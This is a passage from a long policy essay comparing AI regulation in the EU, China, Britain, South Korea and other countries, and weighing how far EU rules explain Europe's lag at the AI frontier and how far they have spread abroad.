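Britain is an imperfect comparison, because it kept the EU's data protection law almost unchanged when it left. It also has London's financial industry, which would attract investment under most kinds of AI regulation. Even if light AI rules explained the whole difference between Britain and France, they would account for only about $20 of the nearly $800 per-person gap with America.

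Britain has produced one of the world's best AI labs. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Britain was an EU member at the time, so European law did not prevent this. DeepMind needed far more money and computing power than it could easily find in Britain, and Google had both. Its headquarters are still in London, but the AI Index counts its models under Google when it ranks organisations.

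Japan has a generous copyright law and an AI Promotion Act without fines, yet private investors put only about $9 per person into Japanese AI companies in 2025, much less than in France or Germany. Light rules are not enough to create a frontier developer. They may still help a country that already has the money and the companies, but Japan's case is not evidence either way.

### China's binding rules

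China is the hardest case for the view that binding rules keep a country from the AI frontier. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures on generative AI have applied to companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in mainland China. Their output must reflect "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state. Providers must also use lawful training data, respect intellectual property and take steps to prevent discrimination.

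A provider whose service could influence public opinion, which covers most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Technical guidance from 2024 sets out how companies should test themselves:

- The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.
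- It writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled.
- It writes at least 500 more that the model should answer, including some about Chinese politics and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent. A company therefore cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

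By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users what they find.

China's rules are stricter than the EU's in one respect. Companies must register a chatbot in China before the public can use it, but they can release a general-purpose model in the EU without the AI Office's permission.

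China nevertheless has the strongest AI developers outside the United States. Alibaba alone released 11 notable models in 2025, while all of Europe released two. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Chinese companies did this with much less compute and little revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

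The design of China's rules helps explain why frontier AI is built there. The rules mainly control what the Chinese public sees, and they exempt research and products that companies do not offer to the public in China. A lab in Hangzhou can train a model, test it for months and sell it abroad before registering anything. The government also wants these companies to succeed. CERRE describes a consistent policy of developing AI since 2017, which now includes spreading its use throughout the economy.

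China's developers have other advantages that a European start-up lacks. State funds invest in them, and censorship has kept Google and Meta out of their home market. Some belong to internet companies that were already rich. Bradford quotes Jack Ma, a co-founder of Alibaba, as saying that China's early lack of internet regulation let the company thrive. If he is right, Alibaba grew large under light rules and later paid for AI research under strict ones. That history would support Vance's side more than China's current law does.

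China therefore shows that a country with binding AI rules can reach the frontier. Its developers might have advanced faster without those rules, but there is no way to test this.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

Economists have much better evidence on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has limited how companies collect and use personal data in the EU since May 2018. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of available apps left the store because of the law, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. They concluded that the law had "substantial costs in foregone innovation".

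This study compares the same store before and after the law, so other changes in 2018 could explain part of the drop. Bradford also notes that many of the missing apps may have been copies of existing ones. Losing copies does little harm to innovation, but nobody can be sure that all the missing apps were copies.

In a study with a stronger design, Jian Jia and colleagues measured how venture funding for young technology companies changed in the EU after May 2018 and subtracted the change in the United States over the same period. This largely removes the effect of a worldwide downturn, but not of an event that affected only one side, such as America's corporate tax cut that year. An early version of the study found that the EU had about 18 percent fewer deals each week than it would otherwise have had, and that the average deal was about 40 percent smaller. These are short-run effects, and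 investors may have become less cautious once they understood the law.

Research on AI companies supports the same conclusion. A survey of AI start-ups by James Bessen and colleagues found that the GDPR could hurt young companies, which often have few customers of their own and so depend on other people's data. Large American companies spent an average of $16 million each preparing for the law, a cost that Google can absorb easily but a company with twelve employees could not.

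Research by Knut Blind and colleagues, cited in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), suggests that the GDPR also moved companies' resources from radical innovation to small improvements. This would be a serious drawback in AI, where a few radical ideas have mattered so much. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported Meyers and de Streel's paper, though it departs from the usual industry line by rejecting deregulation as a general remedy.

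The GDPR studies are only a rough guide to the AI Act's effects. The GDPR took effect all at once for almost every company with a website. The AI Act is taking effect in stages and places its heaviest duties on far fewer companies, and its high-risk rules do not apply yet. Meyers and de Streel report that critics often say the Act creates disproportionate barriers for European developers, but this criticism does not show how much the Act burdens them.

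### Draghi against Bradford

The best-known European critic of these laws is Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. The Commission asked him to report on Europe's competitiveness, and when he presented his report in September 2024, he attacked the GDPR and the AI Act in particular. "We are killing our companies," he said, according to ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency. He is milder in the report itself, where he praises the aims of both laws but objects to their complexity and the risk that they overlap, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*.

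Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* counts about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Large companies, which are often American, can afford lawyers to deal with them all, but a small European company may decide to stay small or leave. Of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

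Bradford attributes the gap to four other causes: a fragmented market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws that discourage risk, and immigration policies that do too little to attract foreign talent. Draghi also blames the fragmented market and the shortage of capital. He says the two are connected because a company that cannot easily expand from Spain into Germany has less use for a large investment. Bradford and Draghi therefore agree on much of the diagnosis, which is easy to miss when politicians quote only Draghi's harshest sentence.

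Bradford and Draghi disagree about whether EU technology law reduces or worsens fragmentation. Bradford reports the Commission's argument that, without the AI Act, companies could have faced a different AI law in each member state. Draghi's argument implies that they face different versions anyway, because national governments add their own requirements and many authorities enforce the rules. They can both be right, since a start-up in Madrid benefits from having one law to read instead of 27, but benefits much less if German and Italian officials interpret that law differently.

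One of Bradford's arguments is weak. She observes that American technology giants have kept innovating despite being the main targets of EU regulation, but this only shows that the world's richest companies can cope with European law. Draghi is worried about companies that are not rich, and the GDPR studies suggest he is right to be. Bradford is more convincing about the frontier itself. For a founder who needs billions of dollars for computing, the lack of European investors is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of technical documentation.

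European regulation has sometimes created industrial leaders. Meyers and de Streel give the example of GSM, the mobile phone standard that the EU required in the 1990s. Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped develop it, became world leaders in network equipment. The EU hoped that the GDPR would create a thriving European privacy technology industry, but it did not. Meyers and de Streel conclude that strict rules help European companies most when they reward something those companies already do well. When the AI Act arrived, few European companies were already good at what it rewards.

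### Cloud companies, electricity and talent

The strongest evidence for the rival explanation concerns cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They could spend profits from search, shopping, advertising and software on AI. Microsoft also invested money and computing power in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google did the same with Anthropic.

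Europe had no companies of this kind to do the same. Bradford cites a 2020 estimate that European companies made up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, compared with 73 percent for American ones. Other investors have not made up the difference. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, almost twice what private investors put into all of Europe's AI companies that year.

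*The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) uses a financial model to compare countries as sites for data centres. It finds that the time a project waits for power matters more than the price of power or the tax rate. In its example, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price for electricity if that let it open a year earlier. The report ranks the United States and the UAE highest.

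Given this finding, critics of European regulation have a stronger case against slow grid connections and building permits than against the AI Act. These delays are partly the result of regulation, and a government can shorten them. But they mostly affect where data centres are built, since a lab in Paris can rent computers in Texas if it can pay for them.

The role of talent is harder to assess. The United States has more AI researchers than any other country, and many came from abroad. But the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including a fall of 80 percent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. Yet American investment more than doubled in 2025. The American lead seems to depend more on the researchers already there than on each year's arrivals, so the drop in arrivals may take years to noticeably weaken it.

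### Products that reach Europe late

The countries that build the most frontier models are not always the ones that use them most. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI adoption is much higher in Singapore and the UAE than in the United States, which ranks 24th, with 28 percent of its population using it. European law's effect on access is a separate question with more direct evidence, including these well-known cases from 2023 to 2025.

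| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | GDPR; the Irish regulator wanted more information |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | The company named none |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | GDPR, over training on users' posts |
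| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies | Withheld | "Unpredictable" regulation, chiefly the GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | The company named none |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act |

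The Digital Markets Act is an EU competition law that makes the largest platforms open parts of their products to rivals. None of the companies in these cases mainly blamed the AI Act, most of which did not yet apply.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate how much a law delays their products, since a late launch may turn customers against the law. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs in October 2024, five months before they could use it on iPhones. The Digital Markets Act's special duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, while the GDPR covered both. This fits well with Apple's explanation that the Digital Markets Act caused the delay, but doesn't show whether Apple needed to wait or chose to.

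Google launched Bard in Britain in March 2023, even though British data protection law was nearly identical to the EU's. The wording of the law therefore cannot have been the whole problem, and the way the Irish regulator applied it probably mattered. Sora reached Britain on the same day as the EU, so leaving the EU did not give British users earlier access to it.

The think tank AEI is therefore right that European regulation has delayed some launches. But most of the delays lasted less than a year, and Bard's late launch in France did not lead Google to move DeepMind out of London. Meta's licence comes closer to affecting development, because it stopped European companies from building products on a free model that their American rivals could use.

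### How much each explanation can carry

By a rough calculation, the GDPR explains only a small part of the gap in AI investment between Europe and the United States. Suppose that the early estimates by Jia and colleagues apply to AI companies and that the effect never faded. With 18 percent fewer deals, each 40 percent smaller, Europe would receive about half the investment it would get without the law. Removing that effect would raise Europe's 2025 total from $21 billion to about $42 billion. The American total was $286 billion, so even under these generous assumptions, the increase would close only about 8 percent of the gap.

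The estimate could still be too low, because an average would greatly understate the loss if one of the start-ups that never got funding in 2018 would have become Europe's OpenAI. But such a company would also have needed enormous amounts of capital and computing power a few years later, and would probably have had to get them from Americans, as DeepMind did.

The AI Act can explain almost none of the gap that existed by 2024. It may have contributed to Europe's weak growth in 2025, though the other problems Draghi identified could also explain that. Capital, market size and the early cloud companies can explain most of the gap at the frontier, because they determine who can pay for the largest training runs. Electricity partly explains where data centres are located, but it explains much less about where labs are.

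These causes can't each be given a percentage, because they reinforce one another. A unified market produces large companies, which attract investors and researchers, who start more companies. Strict regulation could also have weakened that process early on, in which case some of the apparent effect of scarce capital would really be an effect of earlier regulation. There is also only one EU to compare with the United States, and the two differ in all these ways at once.

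The data are also sensitive to definitions and statistical methods. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that IT infrastructure received 65 percent of European AI venture capital in 2025 by one count, but 28 percent when only EU members are included. Most of the larger figure came from one combination of investor and country. The paper also finds that AI hiring rises after venture capital does, but only when the researchers adjust for differences between countries and years. A single large deal or a different definition of "European" could therefore look like the effect of a law.

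## Are EU rules followed and copied abroad?

Europe builds few frontier models, so most of its influence over AI elsewhere has to come from its rules. In August 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that companies would follow parts of the law outside Europe (the de facto Brussels effect) and that other governments would enact something similar (the de jure effect). Since then, most of the big American developers have signed an EU code, and a few countries have passed laws that resemble the Act. It is much harder to find a company that has changed how it treats people outside Europe because of the Act, or a country that has copied its penalties.

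### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung build on Bradford's conditions, and much of their argument about companies depends on what they call "early forking". A company that wants a separate version of a product for Europe may have to split the design early and then maintain two sets of software, so selling the European version everywhere can be cheaper. Some foreign customers may also see EU compliance as a sign of quality.

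By this reasoning, they thought a worldwide effect was particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, some legal software and some systems that sort people by biometric data. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and various government uses, because those markets are more regional. For example, a program that scores Polish borrowers from Polish records has few buyers in Chile. They saw a modest chance that companies would label AI content everywhere, since removing the labels outside Europe could look dishonest. They saw only a small chance that the Act's bans would affect products abroad.

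Governments might copy the Act because they think it is good law, or because the EU promotes it in international bodies or rewards copying in trade deals. If a country's companies already meet EU rules, its government could also adopt similar rules at little extra cost to them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected copying to be most likely among the EU's close trading partners, and more likely in China than in the United States.

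Alex Engler's rival forecast for Brookings, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, predicted only a limited Brussels effect. According to Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), Engler expected companies to vary greatly in how well they could get around the requirements, keep their European operations separate or resist strict enforcement.

It is too early to tell who was right about the products that Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about. Those are mostly high-risk systems, and the Omnibus delayed the duties on them until at least December 2027. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a strong effect partly because they thought the EU had high regulatory capacity. That assumption already looks optimistic, because the AI Office has a small staff for its task.

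### Companies that cite the Act

The most widely quoted evidence on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company. It collected public statements about AI from almost 3,000 large companies worldwide. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47 percent of the companies that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation called this a Brussels effect and said it "is not yet broad-based, but it is visible, significant".

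Few companies cite the AI Act. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) found that 13 percent of companies said they followed a formal framework for governing AI, and that 53 percent of those named the Act. That is about 7 percent of the sample, or roughly 205 companies, about 96 of them outside the EU.

The 47 percent figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because at least 77 percent of the companies in the sample were outside the EU. About 4 percent of these non-EU companies cited the Act, compared with at least 16 percent of EU companies. In Asia, the region with the most companies in the sample, about 2 percent did.

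Companies with a framework cited the Act more than four times as often as the voluntary one from NIST, the American standards agency. American companies made up 35 percent of the non-EU companies citing the Act. In information technology, the industry that matters most here, one in five American companies in the sample mentioned it.

The Act applies to a foreign company that sells an AI system in the EU, or whose system produces output that people use there. Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but that cannot be inferred from where they are headquartered. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes the Act's legal reach abroad from the copying of EU law by foreign legislatures, and Network Law Review distinguishes it from the narrow Brussels effect. An American software company that follows the Act for its German customers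 is obeying a law that applies to it. The de facto Brussels effect begins when the company also follows the Act for customers in Texas, where the Act does not apply.

The Foundation had a language model read annual reports, policies and web pages and record only what companies stated explicitly. Staff checked at least a tenth of the sample. This is a sensible way to find out what thousands of companies disclose, but a company can cite the Act in a policy document without changing any of its products. Hajdari reports that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Across the whole sample, 2.7 percent reported keeping a formal register of their AI models, which a company would need in some form before it could apply any rule to all its models.

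Non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI plan and board oversight. This does not show that the Act improved their governance, because companies that already take AI governance seriously are probably more likely to cite a foreign law about it. They also tend to be large and to work in technology.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Some frontier developers have made a more specific commitment by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 21 companies have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese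 developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's safety duties cover any company that deploys a model above the compute threshold in the EU, whether or not it signs the Code, and companies that don't sign must prove compliance by other means, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

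Signing the Code of Practice is weak evidence that a company agrees with the EU, because companies had to comply with the AI Act anyway and the Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Google signed while warning, in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI".

A year later Meta did sign a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. It announced the decision five days before the labelling duties began, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). Companies that sign agree to mark AI-generated images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people cannot perceive. They must also offer a tool that detects the marks, free of charge in most cases.

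This will be a good test of Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction about labels. An image made in Lyon keeps its watermark when someone posts it in Dallas, and Meta gains little by leaving the watermark out of images made in Dallas. But Meta announced its labelling plans in February 2024, more than two years before the EU duty applied, and China has required hidden labels since September 2025. If Meta ends up marking all its AI images worldwide, the EU duty will be only one of several causes.

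### Do signatories follow the Code worldwide?

None of the large signatories has publicly promised to follow the whole Code for users everywhere. They may still follow parts of it worldwide, since safety tests and protection against theft are hard to confine to Europe.

The clearest public sign of this is Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, which describes a single framework for assessing risks, protecting models from theft and responding to safety incidents. The company uses it to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, "and other regulatory requirements". Bradford would expect a company to use one framework for several laws when separate ones cost too much. However, the law that Anthropic names is California's, so the single framework cannot be attributed to EU rules alone.

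Some of the influence also ran from the companies to Brussels. In 2023, almost two years before the Code, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. The Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as setting out "state-of-the-art practices". When Anthropic follows the Code in Texas, it may be continuing to follow its own policy. EU law still adds something, because a company can weaken a voluntary policy whenever it likes, whereas the AI Office can fine it for neglecting a legal duty. But the law adds less than comparing the Code with a company's current practice would suggest.

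There is also evidence that companies can handle their European services separately when they want to. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article sympathetic to the Act, acknowledges that some American companies redesigned only their European services after earlier EU digital laws. The late European launches of AI products between 2023 and 2025 are further evidence of this.

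The EU has shown that it can influence foreign developers by bringing them under its supervision, which changes how American companies deal with a European regulator. There is little evidence that it has changed what these companies do for people outside Europe. Better evidence would be a developer that added a test, delayed a model or removed training data worldwide because of the Act. Such cases may exist, but companies have little reason to publicize them.

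### South Korea's version

South Korea is the most important country to have followed the EU in passing a single AI law for the whole economy. Its parliament approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the first such law that any country had fully implemented. The EU had planned to apply its high-risk duties from August 2026 and then delayed them, so Korea's law was complete before the EU law it drew on.

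The Korean law puts most of its duties on "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care, hiring and loan decisions. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to label its output. Most of this resembles the EU's law, but CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, points out that Korea left out the bans and the heavy checks before launch. A developer of a high-impact system reviews its risks, and outside certification is optional. Officials do most of their work after the system is on the market.

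The fines differ even more. Korea's maximum is ₩30 million, which CEPA puts at about €21,000. The EU's maximum for a large company that breaks its rules on high-risk systems is at least €15 million, roughly 700 times as much. The Korean government has said it would not fine anyone for at least the first year. A fine of €21,000 would not matter to Google, but a public finding that it had broken Korean law might.

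According to Park, Korea's AI law began as an EU-style law because the main regulator stood to gain from one and citizens' groups had political influence. Then companies adopted AI quickly, other countries turned to lighter rules, and the government set out to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. After parliament had passed it, the regulator changed the law's logic through administrative rules, without amending the statute.

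The original design protected "affected persons" from the companies that develop and use AI, while the new rules protect "users", including businesses, from the companies that supply it. Suppose a bank buys a program that decides who gets a loan. The original design would mainly have protected the applicant from both the bank and the developer. Under the new rules, the bank is a user whom the developer must protect, even though the bank decides how to use the program and the applicant has no say. Park argues that this puts responsibility in the wrong place, and reports that a presidential council has since called for amendments.

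Korea's AI law strongly resembles the EU AI Act, but a job applicant in Seoul would get much weaker protection than an applicant in Paris would be entitled to under the AI Act. Counting similar laws can therefore give a misleading picture of how far other countries have copied EU rules.

### Vietnam, Peru, Brazil and Canada

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, requires an assessment of high-risk systems before use, and makes companies tell people when they are dealing with AI. In 2023, Peru passed a short law to promote AI, and in 2025 it added detailed rules that prohibit some uses and treat others as high-risk. CEPA counted two AI laws and seventeen bills in Peru that drew on the EU's approach, but cited analysts who warned that the country lacks the capacity to enforce them.

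Brazil and Canada have produced AI bills. Brazil's Senate approved one in December 2024, after industry had weakened some of its high-risk provisions, and sent it to the lower house. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died without a final vote in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Later that year, CEPA still listed it as one of the two measures most similar to the EU law among major economies.

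| Law | Risk tiers | Maximum fine | What affected people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties only, and the rest | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Ask for an explanation of some high-risk decisions; complain to a regulator |
| South Korea, in force 2026 | High-impact and generative AI; no bans | ₩30 million | Ask for an explanation where that is technically and reasonably possible |
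| Vietnam, in force 2026 | High, medium and low, plus prohibited acts | Left to government decrees | Claim compensation when a high-risk system causes harm |
| Peru, law of 2023 and rules of 2025 | Prohibited, high-risk and acceptable uses | No fines specific to AI | Receive notice; rely on human oversight of high-risk uses |
| Brazil, bill | Excessive (banned), high-risk and the rest | R$50 million, or 2% of turnover in Brazil | Ask for an explanation, contest a decision and ask for human review |
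| Canada, bill that lapsed in 2025 | High-impact systems | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue | Few new individual rights |

Countries copy the EU's risk tiers most readily. The tiers are easy to explain, and they let a government promise to leave most AI alone. Large fines are much rarer. None of the laws passed outside the EU had a fine in its text large enough to worry a frontier developer. The two bills with serious penalties had not become law when CEPA wrote, and one of them, Canada's, will never become law in that form.

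Most other rich democracies did not follow the EU's approach. CEPA lists Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan as preferring guidance, existing law or narrow changes. Norway, which is not an EU member, is bringing the AI Act into its national law, but it belongs to the EU's single market and has agreed to adopt most of that market's rules.

### Why the copies are few

CEPA gives several reasons why other countries might not copy the EU's AI Act. The Act is hard to copy because it combines product safety checks, fundamental rights and voluntary codes, which the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls a "patchwork effect". The EU also legislated before countries had agreed on much in international talks on AI. And many governments expect AI to bring more benefits than risks, so a law that imposes large costs before a product launches does not appeal to them.

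The last explanation is convincing, but CEPA overstates the costs when it says start-ups must pay auditors before they launch anything. Most AI systems are not high-risk, and most companies with high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. However, a foreign minister's beliefs about the Act may matter more than its requirements, and CEPA's overstatement is common.

Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that governments' goals have changed. When the EU exported its privacy rules, few countries hoped to build their own Google. Many now want their own data centres and their own language models, trained on their own languages. A government that is trying to create a national AI company has reason to hesitate before imposing EU-style compliance requirements on it.

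Governments also have less incentive to copy the AI Act than to copy the GDPR. If the EU decides that a country's privacy law is good enough, companies can send Europeans' personal data there freely. Crum notes that this gave countries a reason to meet the EU's standard. The AI Act offers no comparable reward. A Brazilian company that wants to sell a hiring tool in Spain has to meet the AI Act whether or not Brazil passes a similar law, so a Brazilian version would help the company little in Europe. Its owners might still want Brazil to copy the Act so that local rivals bear the same costs, as the California effect would predict, but so far few companies seem to have pushed for that.

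### Export or mutual learning?

Crum thinks AI regulation is a case of what political scientists call experimentalist governance, not of the EU exporting its rules. Several governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution, so each tries something, watches the others and borrows what seems to work. On this view the AI Act is one experiment among many, and the EU should expect to learn from other countries as well as teach them.

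Crum's main reason is that AI involves much deeper uncertainty than earlier targets of EU law. Privacy and defamation were old problems, so lawmakers could build on existing law. Nobody has long experience with mass automation of office work or with systems that might escape human control. The Act is also unusually open-ended, because much of it requires companies to follow a process and leaves the substance to later standards and codes.

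Crum also doubts that a few giants will dominate the AI market as they dominate the internet. This reason is weaker, at least for frontier models, because only a small number of companies make them.

When the article appeared in August 2025, Crum considered it too early to test the theory on actual laws. Later events fit the theory fairly well. Korea borrowed a framework and then rewrote it, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because European companies feared American and Chinese rivals. The EU had also borrowed from the US. Biden's order of October 2023 used a compute threshold to identify the most powerful models, and EU negotiators agreed on their own threshold that December.

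A weakness of this theory is that "learning" suggests governments change their rules because they have seen evidence of what works, and there is very little evidence about any of these laws. Korea changed course before it had enforced anything. Its government was responding to other countries' actions and its own industrial ambitions, which looks more like competition than learning from evidence.

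### Product safety without the rights

Almada and Radu (2024) raised an earlier objection in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that may make the lack of copies less disappointing for Europeans. They expected the Act to spread and worried that its product safety approach would spread with it. The EU has no general power to pass laws that protect fundamental rights, but it can harmonize rules for its single market. It therefore based the Act on that power and wrote it as a product safety law, like those for toys or lifts.

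Product safety law measures a risk by multiplying how likely a harm is by how severe it would be. This works reasonably well for lifts, because engineers can estimate how often a cable will snap, but badly for many rights. If a hiring tool ranks mothers slightly lower than equally qualified men, each lost place is a small harm, and most will not change who gets the job. But if thousands of employers use the same tool, many women will lose work, and this may not show up in any single employer's risk assessment.

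Almada and Radu also object that the Act's requirements are abstract, so companies and private standards bodies decide what they mean in practice. Few members of the public take part in those decisions. If other countries copy this model, they will copy its gaps, and the EU may then find it harder to agree on stronger protection in international treaties.

The final Act includes some rights protection beyond ordinary product safety, such as the impact assessments that public bodies must carry out. Europeans can also rely on privacy law, discrimination law and independent courts where the Act doesn't protect them. The objection therefore applies more strongly to countries that copy the Act than to the EU. Vietnam has risk tiers and conformity assessments, but its courts answer to the Communist Party. Someone there who believes the police have misused an AI system has little chance of proving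 it, even if the developer classified the system's risk carefully.

Brazil's bill is the best counterexample. It borrows the EU's risk tiers but also gives people rights to contest decisions and request human review, which in some respects go further than the AI Act. Which parts of the Act a country keeps seems to depend on how much its politicians and courts already care about individual rights.

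### Pressure from Washington

Countries that adopt EU-style digital laws now risk US tariffs. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on "Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties", telling officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations burden American companies. The accompanying White House fact sheet named two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. Its complaints included Brazil's treatment of American digital companies. That November, South Korea promised in a joint fact sheet with the United States that its digital laws, including rules for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

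Such pressure can work quickly. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

These measures targeted taxes and rules on platforms and data, and none was mainly about an AI law. A government drafting an AI law could still conclude that it risks similar measures, particularly since the Action Plan told American diplomats to argue against "burdensome regulations" in international bodies. But that risk has not deterred every government. Vietnam, which sells far more to the United States than it buys, passed its AI law less than two months after agreeing on a trade framework with Washington. In explaining Korea's change of course, Park emphasizes domestic ambitions and the worldwide shift toward lighter rules. American policy probably contributed to that shift, but nobody has separated its effect from those of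 other causes.

American pressure may have had more effect in Brussels. Crum reports that US objections, along with similar complaints from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act. If that pressure helped delay the Act's high-risk duties, it also helped delay the main test of whether foreign companies will follow them.

Judging by these statutes, the EU's AI rules have had much less influence abroad than its privacy law did. A few governments have borrowed the EU's categories, but fewer have adopted its duties in full, and those that have passed laws have mostly left out the penalties that would make a foreign developer comply.

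### The vocabulary has spread furthest

Officials in many countries now describe AI policy as "risk-based", separate high-risk from low-risk uses, and call for "trustworthy" AI. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the spread of this language might become one of the Act's most important effects, because the EU would be the first to turn a vague phrase like "trustworthy AI" into specific requirements. CEPA has since found that governments borrowed the EU's language about trust without adopting its rules.

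Even the language of AI policy abroad comes only partly from the EU. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. In Africa, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI seems to be a more common model. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO report that Nigeria's national strategy explicitly drew on it, as did strategies in Kenya, Ghana and Mauritius. UNESCO has an interest in saying so, but a non-binding text that requires no regulator or fines is plausibly easier for a government with a small budget to adopt.

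A shared vocabulary changes little for people whom an AI system has treated unfairly, because a government can call its policy risk-based and still give them no way to complain. It could matter more after a single scandal or fatal accident, which CEPA suggests could lead politicians to look for a law they can copy quickly. The AI Act would be the most complete one available, and their officials would already know its categories.

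## Do companies move to escape rules?

Few countries have copied the AI Act's duties and penalties, so a company that dislikes European rules can find looser ones in most of the world. Politicians often warn that companies will move there. Companies do move legal addresses, sales offices and data centres, but by late 2026 no leading AI developer was known to have moved its main research team abroad to escape a law.

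### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri and colleagues describe a game in which a company can comply with a rule, evade it or leave the market, and a government can tolerate evasion or pursue it across borders. Technology companies have done all three.

OpenAI complied when the Italian data protection authority ordered it in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and restored access about four weeks after the block.

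Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from scraped photographs, did not comply. Several European authorities fined it, including the Dutch authority, which imposed a €30.5 million fine in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. The authorities could fine the company from Europe, but it had little there for them to seize.

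Partial evasion is more common, and Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland as an example. The GDPR generally puts the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters in charge of its case, and many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland. They argue that these companies captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement. That claim is too strong, since Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, although other European regulators had to overrule the Irish one to get that fine. Ireland is also the best evidence that where a company is based can matter a great deal under some laws.

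Google left China. In 2010 it stopped censoring its search results for Chinese users and redirected them to its Hong Kong site.

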